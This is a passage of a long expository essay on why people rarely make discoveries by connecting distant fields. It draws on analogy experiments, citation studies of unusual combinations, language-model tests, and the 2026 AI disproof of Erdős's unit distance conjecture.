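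Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, and Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe comparing performance with and without a hint as a common way to study how people retrieve earlier problems. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, looked for ways to make people more likely to notice the connection. One was to add a second story with the same solution, in which a fire chief has neighbours surround a burning shed and throw their buckets of water all at once. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that two stories produced more transfer than one, both before and after the hint. Comparing examples seems to help people extract the general idea and recognise it elsewhere.

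Without prompting, people tend to recall earlier situations that resemble the problem in front of them. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) write in *Reviving inert knowledge* that some transfer is based on deeper structure, but that most reminders seem to come from surface similarities, such as similar characters and settings. A story about a general readily reminds people of another story about a general. This is unhelpful for discovery across fields, where the same structure usually appears under different names.

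A connection that someone notices may still be wrong or hard to use. In another of the 1980 experiments, students had to work out for themselves how the general could take the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another, ten went on to suggest spreading the radiation over time, compared with only three of the other 21 students. The analogy is fair, but the treatment would be useless because it affects the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

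*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes an experiment in which Novick and Holyoak taught students to solve a problem about planting a garden, then gave them problems with the same mathematical structure about arranging a marching band and packing cookies. Only 50–68% succeeded, even when the researchers told them exactly which numbers corresponded.

### Minutes in an experiment, years in a laboratory

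These results may not apply to scientists, because the students were novices who spent minutes on a problem they didn't care about, whereas scientists spend years on theirs. A scientist with an unsolved problem in mind might notice a solution when they come across it. Swanson's own ailments may have helped him in this way.

The evidence is mixed on whether working on a problem first helps people use a cue they meet later. In the 1980 study, 20 students worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading the fortress story. After reading it, 35% found the solution without a hint, about the same as among students who had read the story first. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people with an unsolved problem did use analogous cues they met later. They compared each person's progress after such a cue with the same person's progress after an irrelevant task, so a break alone does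 not explain the difference. Experiments this short cannot show what happens when someone keeps a problem in mind for ten years.

Expertise does not fully prevent these failures either. Kilov mentions studies in which strong chess players solved four puzzles using the same pattern, used it again on a fifth, and missed a better move that less experienced players found. He also cites evidence that neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart disease. From this and the fortress experiments, he concludes that most intelligent human behaviour would not meet a standard that required flexible reasoning by analogy. This is close to the claim that Patel's question rests on a poor human baseline.

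The chess studies support Kilov, since the players knew enough to find the better move. The neurologists are less relevant because they may know too little cardiology, whereas Patel asked about someone who knows both fields. Kilov also accepts that experts sometimes make genuine connections across fields, as physicists did when they used the inverse square law for both gravity and electric forces. His argument is about what people typically do, but discoveries can come from unusual cases.

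In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes a year he spent observing scientists in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He recorded their weekly meetings on audio or video and interviewed the presenting scientist before and after. He relied on the meetings because scientists often could not remember afterwards how an idea had developed.

Dunbar analysed 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. Two people independently marked every case in which a scientist used some other piece of knowledge to explain or change an idea. They found 99 analogies, about six per meeting. Forty were comparisons within the same organism, and 57 were with another organism. Only two came from outside biology, and the scientists used both to explain something, not to form a hypothesis or plan an experiment. In one such analogy, a scientist compared a chance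 laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare.

Dunbar also doubts some famous stories about distant analogies. He cites historians who argue that the solar system played no part in Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the structure of the atom, and that August Kekulé's image of a snake played no part in his discovery of the structure of benzene. Scientists may have used such comparisons mainly to explain discoveries they had already made. If so, anecdotes make discovery by distant analogy look more common than it is.

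Still, requiring a connection to come from outside biology is a strict test of distance. In one of Dunbar's illustrations, a scientist works out what a malaria gene does from a similar gene in clams. Malaria researchers and clam researchers may well read different journals, so this could count as a discovery by connection. Scientists in the study often drew on other organisms when they formed hypotheses.

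In 31 of the 57 comparisons with another organism, however, the scientists had used a computer to search a database for genes with a similar sequence, rather than relying on memory. This is much like Swanson's approach. Molecular biologists avoided the difficulty of noticing a match by building a tool that shows them the matching gene, which serves roughly the same purpose as the hint in the fortress experiments.

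Another objection to the laboratory experiments is that the experimenter chose the analogy. Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar found that people produce more distant analogies when they choose their own source. A student who solved the tumour problem by thinking of something else would show no transfer from the fortress story. Something like this may have happened in the 1980 study. One student said he solved the problem by remembering an advertisement about repairing expensive light bulbs, in which lasers from several angles pass harmlessly through the glass and fuse the broken filament where they meet. He had also read the fortress story, so it is unclear which came to mind first.

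Studies that let people choose their own analogies show that people can think of distant ones, but not how many useful ones they miss. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) point out that observations in natural settings record which analogies people picked, but cannot show whether better ones were available. The fortress experiments can show how often students miss a useful analogy, because the experimenters know what the students have read.

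The experiments are good evidence that people often fail to notice a useful connection unprompted, even a few minutes after learning what they need. They don't measure how many discoveries a scientist makes in a career, which also depends on how many chances the scientist has. For example, Dunbar counted 54 analogies that scientists in the 16 meetings used for purposes other than explanation, and none came from outside biology. If one in a hundred such analogies came from outside biology, a sample of 54 would still be more likely than not to contain none. Yet at that rate a laboratory with weekly meetings would produce one about every 30 weeks, or dozens over its leader's career. Most would probably lead nowhere, but a few good ones would be enough for a distinguished career.

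### Language models on newly written problems

The tumour problem is a poor test of a language model. Psychologists have published it with its solution for decades, so Puranam and colleagues think it is probably in the training data. A model that gives the right answer may be reproducing the published solution, whether or not the prompt includes a story about a fortress.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, on the tumour problem. Given the problem alone, GPT-3 proposed injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. It gave the intended solution when the fortress story came first, but went back to the injection when researchers added irrelevant stories. Irrelevant stories seem to make it harder for people to notice the connection too, though the difference in the 1980 experiments was too small to be statistically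 reliable.

Puranam and colleagues wrote new problems for 199 business students and for GPT-4, in the version available in September 2024. Everyone first read two stories. One described a doctor who treats a tumour with beams from several angles. The other, which the researchers wrote themselves, was about shipwrecked sailors who believed that dolphins push people to safety. The dolphins actually push people in all directions, but only those who reach land survive to tell the story.

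Each student or run of the model then had to solve one of two problems. In the first, a factory needs a new way to get its supplies, and neither road nor rail can carry everything. The tumour story suggests splitting the supplies among several routes. In the second, a company makes a training course compulsory after a successful voluntary trial, and productivity falls. Employees who disliked the course could drop out of the trial, so the company had heard only from those who finished, as with the sailors.

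| Problem | Students, no hint | Students, with a hint | GPT-4, no hint | GPT-4, with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory supplies | 6.3% | 8.7% | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Training course | 20.3% | 37% | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

On the factory problem, GPT-4 showed an extreme form of the failure seen in the students of 1980. It had been given the relevant story and could use it well, but almost never did until the researchers suggested using a story. The business students did badly with or without the suggestion, so noticing the story's relevance was not their only difficulty. On the training problem, GPT-4 hardly needed help. It may not have relied on the dolphin story, since the error of counting only survivors is a standard topic in statistics. The researchers did not test the model without the stories, so we can't tell whether the story helped.

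Puranam and colleagues also asked which story each participant had used. After the hint, GPT-4 named the right story in all 30 runs, but it also named the wrong one in 29 of them. In 92 cases, students named the right story 30 times and the wrong one 12 times. The researchers conclude that models are better at producing candidate analogies and people are better at screening them. The evidence on screening is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 could still solve the problem when it named an irrelevant story. Models have also improved a great deal since September 2024.

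More recent work suggests that models are good at using a concept from a distant domain once they have one. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), people and language models drew ideas from randomly chosen concepts in other domains. People tended to borrow surface features, such as how something looks, while models tended to borrow structure or function. People making less effort may not fully explain this difference. When the researchers told several models to answer like a lazy person who doesn't think much, the answers got shorter but still relied mostly on structure.

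*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which models had to tell deep analogies between stories from superficial ones. The models did well when the deep analogy was also visible on the surface, but struggled when it wasn't. According to Gentner and colleagues, people have much the same weakness.

A general instruction can lead models to draw analogies from more distant fields. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) compared ways of prompting Claude, GPT and Gemini models to solve scientific problems. A language model scored how far each analogy was from the field of the problem. The average scores were 6.8 to 7.5 with a method designed to make the models reason by analogy, compared with 2.3 to 3.4 when the prompt did not ask for another field. The analogies were about equally deep in structure in both cases. These ratings do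 not show how many correct discoveries the models made.

Gick and Holyoak had to know the answer already to tell students that one of three stories would help. But anyone can tell a model to look for analogies in distant fields without knowing where the answer lies, and a program can repeat that instruction for thousands of unsolved problems.

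## How rare unusual combinations are in published research

The experiments on analogy followed small groups of students for a few minutes each, while the published record covers millions of scientists over decades. Nobody can read all of it, so researchers count unusual combinations, which are pairs of sources or topics that seldom appear together in other papers. A paper that cites both a psychiatry journal and a genetics journal has probably used something from each field. Citing both is far from making a discovery, but a computer can check every reference list for such pairs.

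### Scoring a reference list

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. They noted the two journals cited in every pair of references in each paper, then counted how often papers published in the same year cited those two journals together. They compared this count with the count expected by chance, which they estimated by having a computer shuffle citations among papers while keeping the number that each paper gave and received.

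Suppose one year's papers cite a neurology journal together with a soil science journal 12 times. If the shuffled records average 30 such pairings, with a standard deviation of 6, the pair's score is (12 − 30) / 6, or −3. A negative score means the pair is unusual, and a positive score means it is conventional. In the real data for 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

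Each paper has a score for each pair. The median score shows how conventional the paper is overall, and the 10th percentile shows whether its oddest pairs are really unusual. In both the 1980s and the 1990s, about 41% of papers had a negative score at the 10th percentile. That is not rare, though Uzzi and colleagues call novel combinations rare. Papers made up mostly of unusual pairs, meaning those with a negative median, were much less common, at 3.54% in the 1980s and 2.67% in the 1990s.

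The 41% figure is high partly because a pair of journals counts as unusual whenever it appears less often than chance would predict. Two large journals from different fields can appear together in hundreds of papers a year and still get a negative score, because random shuffling would pair them even more often. A negative score therefore doesn't show that a paper has made a new connection.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter test. They searched 661,643 research articles from 2001 for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together since 1980. To exclude trivial pairs, they ignored the less-cited half of all journals and counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. Only 11% of the articles contained a new pair, and just over half of those contained exactly one.

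They also gave more weight to new pairs of distant journals. For each journal in a new pair, they looked at which other journals papers had recently cited alongside it. If the two were usually cited with the same journals, combining them was easy, and the pair adds little to the paper's score. If they had no such journals in common, the pair adds a full point. A paper counts as highly novel if its total is in the top 1% for its field.

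One highly novel paper concerns valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder that can also cause birth defects. Doctors used it widely without knowing how it worked. Peter Klein and colleagues connected published findings about the drug with separate research on histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps to switch genes off. They guessed that the drug blocks the enzyme, and their experiments confirmed it. Researchers already knew that blocking this enzyme can stop cancer cells from multiplying, so the result prompted many studies of valproic acid as a cancer drug. The paper cites 42 journals, which form 861 pairs. Nine pairs were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, and their combined score was 6.89.

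This was a discovery by connection, but we could not have known that from the score alone. A paper could score just as well by borrowing a statistical method from a distant field, or by mentioning several distant fields in its introduction. The score can also miss real connections. The magnesium and migraine papers that Swanson connected hardly cited each other, but both groups belonged to medicine, and other papers may often have cited the same journals together for unrelated reasons.

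Combinations that cross disciplines are rarely new. Fewer than 8% of cross-disciplinary journal pairs were new, although about 96% of the new pairs joined journals from different disciplines. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists’ performance* gives the example of solid state physics, where combining physics with chemistry or engineering is now routine.

### The later success of unusual papers

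Uzzi and colleagues also checked how often papers became hits, meaning the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. The table shows hit rates for papers from 1990 to 2000. "Highly conventional" papers are those with a median score in the upper half.

| | With an unusual combination | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

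The most successful papers added something unusual to a large body of familiar work. The valproic acid paper largely fits this pattern, since only nine of its 861 pairs were new.

For the stricter measure, Wang and colleagues followed citations for 15 years and adjusted for field, number of authors and number of references. Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1% in their field than papers with no new pairs, an increase from roughly 1 paper in 100 to 1.6. They also had 15% higher odds of landing in the least-cited tenth rather than the middle. Their advantage came mostly from citations in other fields, and it came late. They were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited in the first two years, and even after 15 years they had no clear advantage in citations from their own field. The measure counts a new pair only if another paper reuses it, which may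 exaggerate the success of novel papers by excluding combinations that nobody took up.

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, compared the combinations in papers with a forecast instead of with chance. They used 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million patents to build a statistical model of which topics and journals researchers would combine next, and counted a combination as surprising if the model gave it a low probability. Biomedical papers with the most surprising mix of cited journals were four times as likely as random papers to reach the top 10% for citations, and those with the most surprising mix of topics were twice as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were most surprising in both respects reached the top 10%.

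Because this method ranks papers against each other, it can't measure how common surprising papers are. The model distinguished real combinations of topics from random ones more than 95% of the time, which Shi and Evans take as evidence that researchers mostly stay close to familiar combinations. This is weak evidence, since a random set of medical terms would look odd to almost anyone.

Unusual combinations do less well on other measures. Wang and colleagues cite work by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, who found that papers with unusual pairs of medical subject headings tended to receive fewer citations. Papers behind Nobel Prizes in medicine combined surprising topics but drew on a less surprising mix of journals than average. Shi and Evans suggest that disciplines prefer to reward work that stays within their borders. Alternatively, the greatest discoveries may mostly come from unusual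 ideas within a field, in which case citation counts overstate the importance of connections between distant fields.

All these hit rates cover only published papers. A scientist who tries to connect two fields and fails usually has nothing to submit. Reviewers may filter out more of these attempts. In an experiment at an American medical school, evaluators gave lower scores to research proposals with many new pairs of topics. Shi and Evans expect that the success of surprising papers depends on the scepticism they have to overcome.

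This filter could reverse the result. In an invented example, scientists make 1,000 attempts at ordinary combinations and 1,000 at unusual ones. The ordinary attempts lead to 500 papers, including 50 hits, and the unusual attempts lead to 50 papers, including 25 hits. Unusual papers are then five times as likely as ordinary ones to be hits, even though unusual attempts produce hits half as often. Without a count of failures, we can't calculate the success rate per attempt from the published record.

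### Who makes the connections

Teams produce unusual combinations more often than individuals do. Uzzi and colleagues found them in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors and 36.1% of single-author papers. A team can cover more fields than one person can.

Shi and Evans found that a paper's chance of being a hit rose with the distance between its authors' usual journals and the one that published it. The chance also rose with the variety within each author's career and the variety among the paper's authors, but more gradually. Biomedical papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. In these papers, scientists from one field had typically solved a problem for readers in another.

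Scientists who change fields often do badly, though. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025) describes an analysis of papers and patents led by Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University. Jones also worked on the 2013 study of unusual combinations. The new analysis found that researchers' work has less impact when they move to a new topic, and that this "pivot penalty" grows with the distance from their earlier research.

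The two findings may be compatible because they measure different distances. A chemist who uses a familiar technique to solve a problem in biology is far from their usual audience but still relies on chemistry, whereas one who also adopts a biologist's methods gives up most of the advantage of being a chemist. On this reading, outsiders succeed when they use the expertise they already have. But neither result comes from an experiment, and scientists who choose to move into another field may differ from those who stay.

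Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied a setting where failures are recorded. Companies posted research problems on the website InnoCentive, usually after their own scientists had failed to solve them, and offered prizes averaging about $30,000. Up to 80,000 scientists could see the problems, and the companies judged solutions without knowing who had sent them. Of 166 problems, 49 (29.5%) were solved. On average, about 240 people read the full description of each problem and ten submitted a solution. Of the roughly 1,640 submissions, 75 won a prize, or about one in 22.

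In a survey, 320 people who had submitted solutions rated how far the problem was from their own expertise on a seven-point scale. Each point further away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The statistical evidence for this is borderline, and it weakened when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. The choice of problems also favoured outsiders. Companies had no need to post problems their own chemists could solve, so the website mostly received problems on which the obvious experts had already failed.

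People who listed fewer scientific interests were, if anything, more likely to win. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their solutions at least partly on earlier ones, either their own or other people's. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on a solution, compared with 33 for those who did not win. The results suggest that a good candidate for this kind of discovery is a specialist who already has part of the answer and will spend nearly three working weeks adapting it, which is more work than the idea of low-hanging fruit implies.

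The economist Robin Hanson recommends breadth instead. In 2026 he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that most of his contributions apply knowledge from one field to problems in another. Someone who knows N fields can look for such opportunities in N(N − 1)/2 pairs of fields, so five fields give ten pairs and ten fields give 45. Hanson says this is why his productivity has risen with age, and that few young people plan a career this way because they find it hard to believe that people in other fields know much.

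Hanson believes connections are plentiful enough to build a career on, but his account is one person's report about himself and gives no examples, as a reader complained in the comments. The formula counts pairs of fields whether or not they contain anything useful. Hanson also expects specialists to resist corrections from outside, at least for a time, which makes it hard to tell whether a contribution they have ignored or rejected was correct.

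### Too little knowledge or too little reward

Perhaps scientists seldom connect distant fields because few of them know two fields well. If so, a reader who does could make many easy discoveries.

Or perhaps more people see such connections, but universities, journals and funders give them little incentive to follow up. Some unpublished connections would then be ideas that somebody has already had and dropped. Many might still be easy to make, but anyone who noticed them again would have to persuade the same journals and funders. Among the four factors that determine the number of discoveries, the shortage would be in following connections up, not in examining pairs.

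Both explanations assume there are good connections to find. If few useful connections exist between distant fields, unusual combinations would be rare even among well-read scientists with generous funders.

The growth of science supports the first explanation. Uzzi and colleagues put the number of new papers at more than 1.4 million a year across 251 fields, which pushes scientists to specialise. According to Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur*, the share of researchers who published less than half of their papers in any single field fell from 55% in the 1960s to below 40% later. If individual breadth were the main constraint, we might expect unusual combinations to have become rarer too. *The Right Job and the Job Right* (2019) found no such decline in pairs of keywords from more than ten million papers published between 1999 and 2013. Teams may have made up for their members'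 narrower range.

There is also plenty of evidence that institutions discourage this work. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable papers, but were more likely to become top-cited in the long run. Works in Progress reports that most scientists think hiring committees look unfavourably on experience outside academia. Stu Feldman of the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures told Times Higher Education that people say "not yet in my career" about interdisciplinary work, though hardly anyone calls it a bad idea.

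A subtler obstacle, according to Hanson, is that experts in a field often use a different version of its ideas from the one outsiders know, so a scholar who brings the expert version to a second field may seem to have got it wrong. Hanson adds that organisers of a conference on two fields tend to invite the most prestigious people from each rather than less prestigious specialists in the overlap.

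Patents allow a rough comparison between the two explanations. Inventors can't know everything either, but patent examiners don't enforce the borders between fields the way scientific reviewers do. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite sources close to their publishing journal about 500% more intensively than distant ones, while inventors cite distant sources at least as readily as close ones. This suggests people can search more widely when the institutions around them allow it.

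The comparison is imperfect because authors also choose references to suit their readers. Scientists want to reassure reviewers, while inventors want to look different from their competitors. Newton presented his laws of gravitation in conventional geometry, although his new calculus had helped him develop them. If modern scientists do something similar, they connect fields more often than their reference lists show.

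Hanson thinks language models could exploit what people have neglected by looking for contradictions between pairs of distant fields and resolving them. So far, scientists do not seem to have used AI mainly for exploration. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study published in January 2026 in which James Evans and colleagues examined 41 million papers. They found that authors who used AI published over three times as many articles as those who did not, but AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

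Even if more people or models crossed between fields, the rewards might not last. Among patents, an inventor's distance from the field does not predict a hit, which Shi and Evans attribute partly to how often inventors move between fields. If scientists moved as often as inventors do, they might soon use up the easiest connections, and the remaining ones might do no better than ordinary research.

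## The unit distance problem and why experts missed the connection

Failed attempts to connect fields rarely reach print, so publication records can't show why people miss a particular connection. In one famous case, experts have discussed the reasons themselves. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture made by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. The conjecture is about distances between points in the plane, but the disproof relies on algebraic number theory, which few people who study such distances know well. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, with a simpler proof and comments from each of them. Several of the comments discuss why nobody had found the answer before.

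The result is a discovery by connection, because the model applied published tools to a problem in another field. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

### Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. A large square grid gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance one and each pair contains two points.

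Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If the spacing is 1/5, a point a steps across and b steps up is one unit away whenever a² + b² = 25. Both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² equal 25, so counting every direction, each point has 12 neighbours one unit away. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* also works through 65, which equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². With a spacing of 1/√65, each point has 16 such neighbours. Points near the edge have fewer, so the best spacing depends on the size of the grid. On a 16-by-16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 pairs and 1/√65 gives 912.

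We can find numbers like 65 using Gaussian integers, which have the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image a − bi gives a² + b². Some primes are the product of two such mirror images. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives results such as 4 + 7i and 8 − i, which correspond to the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares, 4² + 7² and 8² + 1².

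Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours. Including 17 gives 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 and 32 neighbours. But one unit then spans √1,105 grid steps instead of √65, so the grid needs about 17 times as many points. The next suitable primes are 29, 37 and 41, so each doubling multiplies the number of points needed by a larger factor than the last.

Erdős's grid therefore has only about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent approaches 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, even 1.001, the number of pairs would stay below that power of n once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, at about n^(4/3).

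### Number fields of growing degree

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with numbers from larger number fields. Adding i to the ordinary fractions gives the numbers a + bi, which form a number field of degree 2 because two fractions, a and b, specify each number. Adding √3 as well gives the numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3, which form a field of degree 4. Primes can split further in a larger field. For example, 13 has two prime factors among the Gaussian integers, but four once √3 is added.

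If a, b, c and d are whole numbers, the complex numbers they define form a grid in four dimensions. Each is a single complex number, so it also has a position in the plane. The model's construction takes a bounded piece of a similar grid in far more than four dimensions and plots its points in the plane. The pattern looks nothing like a square grid, but a great many pairs of points are exactly one unit apart.

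Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) gives a rough calculation that explains the gain. In a field of degree D, a prime p can split into D factors, which form D/2 mirror-image pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(D/2) combinations, so a single prime supplies D/2 doublings. However, the grid has D dimensions, and fitting these combinations into it multiplies the number of points by p^(D/2). Each doubling therefore still multiplies the number of points by p, as in Erdős's grid.

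Choosing a larger field once and then adding more primes therefore doesn't help, because the primes get bigger and n must grow by a larger factor for each doubling. The model kept the set of primes fixed and increased the degree of the field. The same few primes then supply more and more doublings, and the factor by which n must grow for each one never rises. As a result, the number of neighbours grows like a fixed power of n, which Erdős had thought impossible.

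In most large number fields, though, whole numbers can factor into primes in more than one way, and a combination of factors may not correspond to a number. The class number of a field measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The model's proof sorts the combinations into classes and uses the class with the most combinations, which works if the class number is small compared with the total number of combinations. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of ever larger fields in which the class number stays small enough and the chosen primes still split.

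Specialists knew that such fields exist. Their construction uses class field theory, a part of algebraic number theory, and a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964. Alon and colleagues found a forerunner of the sorting argument in a 2007 paper by Ellenberg and Venkatesh on a different problem.

Tao also describes an intermediate construction, which came to light after OpenAI's proof with the help of Anthropic's model Mythos. It uses fields built from square roots and needs less number theory. In this comparison, c stands for a different positive constant in each row:

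| Construction | Number of primes | Degree of the field | Pairs one unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | Grows | Fixed | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| Mythos | Grows | Grows | n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI | Fixed | Grows | n^(1 + c) |

The model's proof did not give a value for its c, and the simplified proof in the companion paper gives only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, tightened every step and reached 0.014, for an exponent of 1.014. The average number of neighbours per point therefore rises by about 1% each time the number of points doubles. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports the same gain, citing Sawin. If Erdős had been right, the gain per doubling would have shrunk towards zero. By July, according to Tao, the best known exponent was about 1.036.

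The new construction beats Erdős's grid only when the number of points is extremely large. If we take the best value of C for the grid and ignore smaller terms, n^1.014 overtakes the grid's count when n has very roughly 10²¹ digits. Understanding AI shows a small pattern built in a similar way, in which 1,345 points form 5,916 pairs at unit distance, while a square grid of only 1,296 points forms 7,632. Nobody was likely to find the new construction by drawing points or having a computer test small cases.

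### Bloom's four conditions

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects Erdős's problems. In the companion paper, he argues that people missed the construction because one good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions:

1. spend significant time on the unit distance problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős often said he believed it;
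3. believe that generalising Erdős's grid to other number fields could work, and spend a long time exploring that;
4. know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems supply the necessary fields.

The first condition is about attention, the second is about belief, and the third is about both, since few people spend months on an approach they expect to fail. Only the fourth is about knowledge. By Bloom's account, someone with all the facts could still have missed this connection by failing to meet any one of the first three conditions, whereas Patel's question rested on the assumption that a person who had memorised enough facts would make it.

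Many people met the first condition. Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry, the problem's field, has thought about it. But the people who knew the right number theory mostly had not. Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar, both number theorists, had never heard of the problem before they saw the solution, and Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the class field theory, knew little more than its statement. Tim Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. Those who had thought about the problem and those who knew the necessary number theory were mostly separate groups, much like the medical literatures that Swanson searched.

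Even the mathematicians who did think about the problem were held back because they believed the conjecture. Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. A closely related conjecture of Erdős's had turned out to be true, so he reasoned that this one probably would too. Mathematicians had also proved that Erdős's bound holds for most other ways of defining distance in the plane, which was further evidence for the conjecture. Bloom thinks most of the human effort went into trying to prove it, which could not have succeeded because the conjecture is false.

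Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 mathematicians gave the problem serious time, and that one in 20 of them met each of the other three conditions. If the conditions were independent, the expected number of people who met all four would be 1,000 / 8,000, or 0.125. A connection can therefore go unnoticed for decades even if no single condition is very rare. The real conditions aren't independent, because someone who knows class field theory is more likely to think of number fields.

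### An expert who looked and failed

Jacob Tsimerman came closest to meeting all four conditions. He is a number theorist at the University of Toronto who won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, two months after the disproof. At a colleague's suggestion, he had briefly tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of number fields whose degree stayed bounded, but he made no progress. He thought of letting the degree grow but found that "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. One has to decide how large the primes should be, how large a piece of the grid to take and how fully the primes must split, and it is hard to intuit how these choices interact.

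Sawin explains in the companion paper why an expert might give up early. The natural first step is to pick one number field and take larger and larger pieces of its grid. He shows that this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks. Because fields of higher degree don't do even slightly better, an expert who tries this sees no reason to go on to a sequence of them.

Tsimerman's attempt shows that the right knowledge and a willingness to doubt the conjecture were not enough. In terms of the four factors behind the number of discoveries, he examined the right pair of fields, but the connection was hard to recognise even then. He tried only briefly, though, so we can't tell what a determined effort would have achieved.

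Wood thinks that if someone had assembled the companion paper's authors a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. She adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group, and the experts had no particular reason to join it. Wood already knew the answer when she made this estimate, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. But Tao gives her estimate some independent support. He considers the intermediate construction a fairly natural modification of Erdős's, and he can easily imagine people or AI finding it first and then improving it. It also does better than Erdős's grid, so someone who had tried it would have had a reason to continue.

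According to Bloom, the model met all four conditions. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's team asked it whether Erdős was right, and that it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. In the edited version that outside experts saw, most of the reasoning was about finding a counterexample. Shankar takes this as a sign of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, a tendency to attempt constructions, or some mixture of these. A tendency to attempt constructions would be less impressive, because trying to build counterexamples is an advantage only when the conjecture is false. Shankar also notes that the model moved quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

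The training data of models available in 2023 very likely included the 1964 theorem and Erdős's grid too, so a lack of facts can't have been the main reason they failed to connect the two. Tsimerman suggests that AI's advantage may come partly from working longer on confusing problems without getting overwhelmed, which the 2023 models could not do.

### Gowers's measure of difficulty

It is hard to judge how impressive a discovery is once everyone knows the answer. In the companion paper, Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He imagines a book of general-purpose hints in which the commonly useful ones have short codes. The measure also has to count the time the expert takes, since someone with unlimited time could try every hint in the book.

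He suggests three hints for the unit distance problem. The first is to look for a counterexample. The second is to generalise the best known construction, which would soon lead a mathematician from the square grid to Gaussian integers and then to other number fields. The third, from Sawin, is to use a sequence of fields of increasing degree while keeping the size of the primes bounded. Sawin thought this would bring substantial progress but probably not make the rest routine.

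The first hint is to disprove the conjecture rather than prove it. Although there are only two options, Gowers argues that this hint gives more than one bit of information, because it would have surprised nearly everyone. If an expert gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, for example, learning that it was false would give about 4.3 bits. Even so, he thinks the full series of hints would be fairly short, because the literature already contained much of what the proof needed.

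Gowers contrasts this with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof that n points in the plane always determine at least about n/log n different distances. The proof nearly settled another famous problem of Erdős's and introduced tools that solved many others. Gowers, who admits to "speculating wildly", guesses that an expert would need far more hints to find it, because it depended on several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. When he first heard about OpenAI's result, he mistook it for a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, which he could imagine a computer finding by trying many things until one worked.

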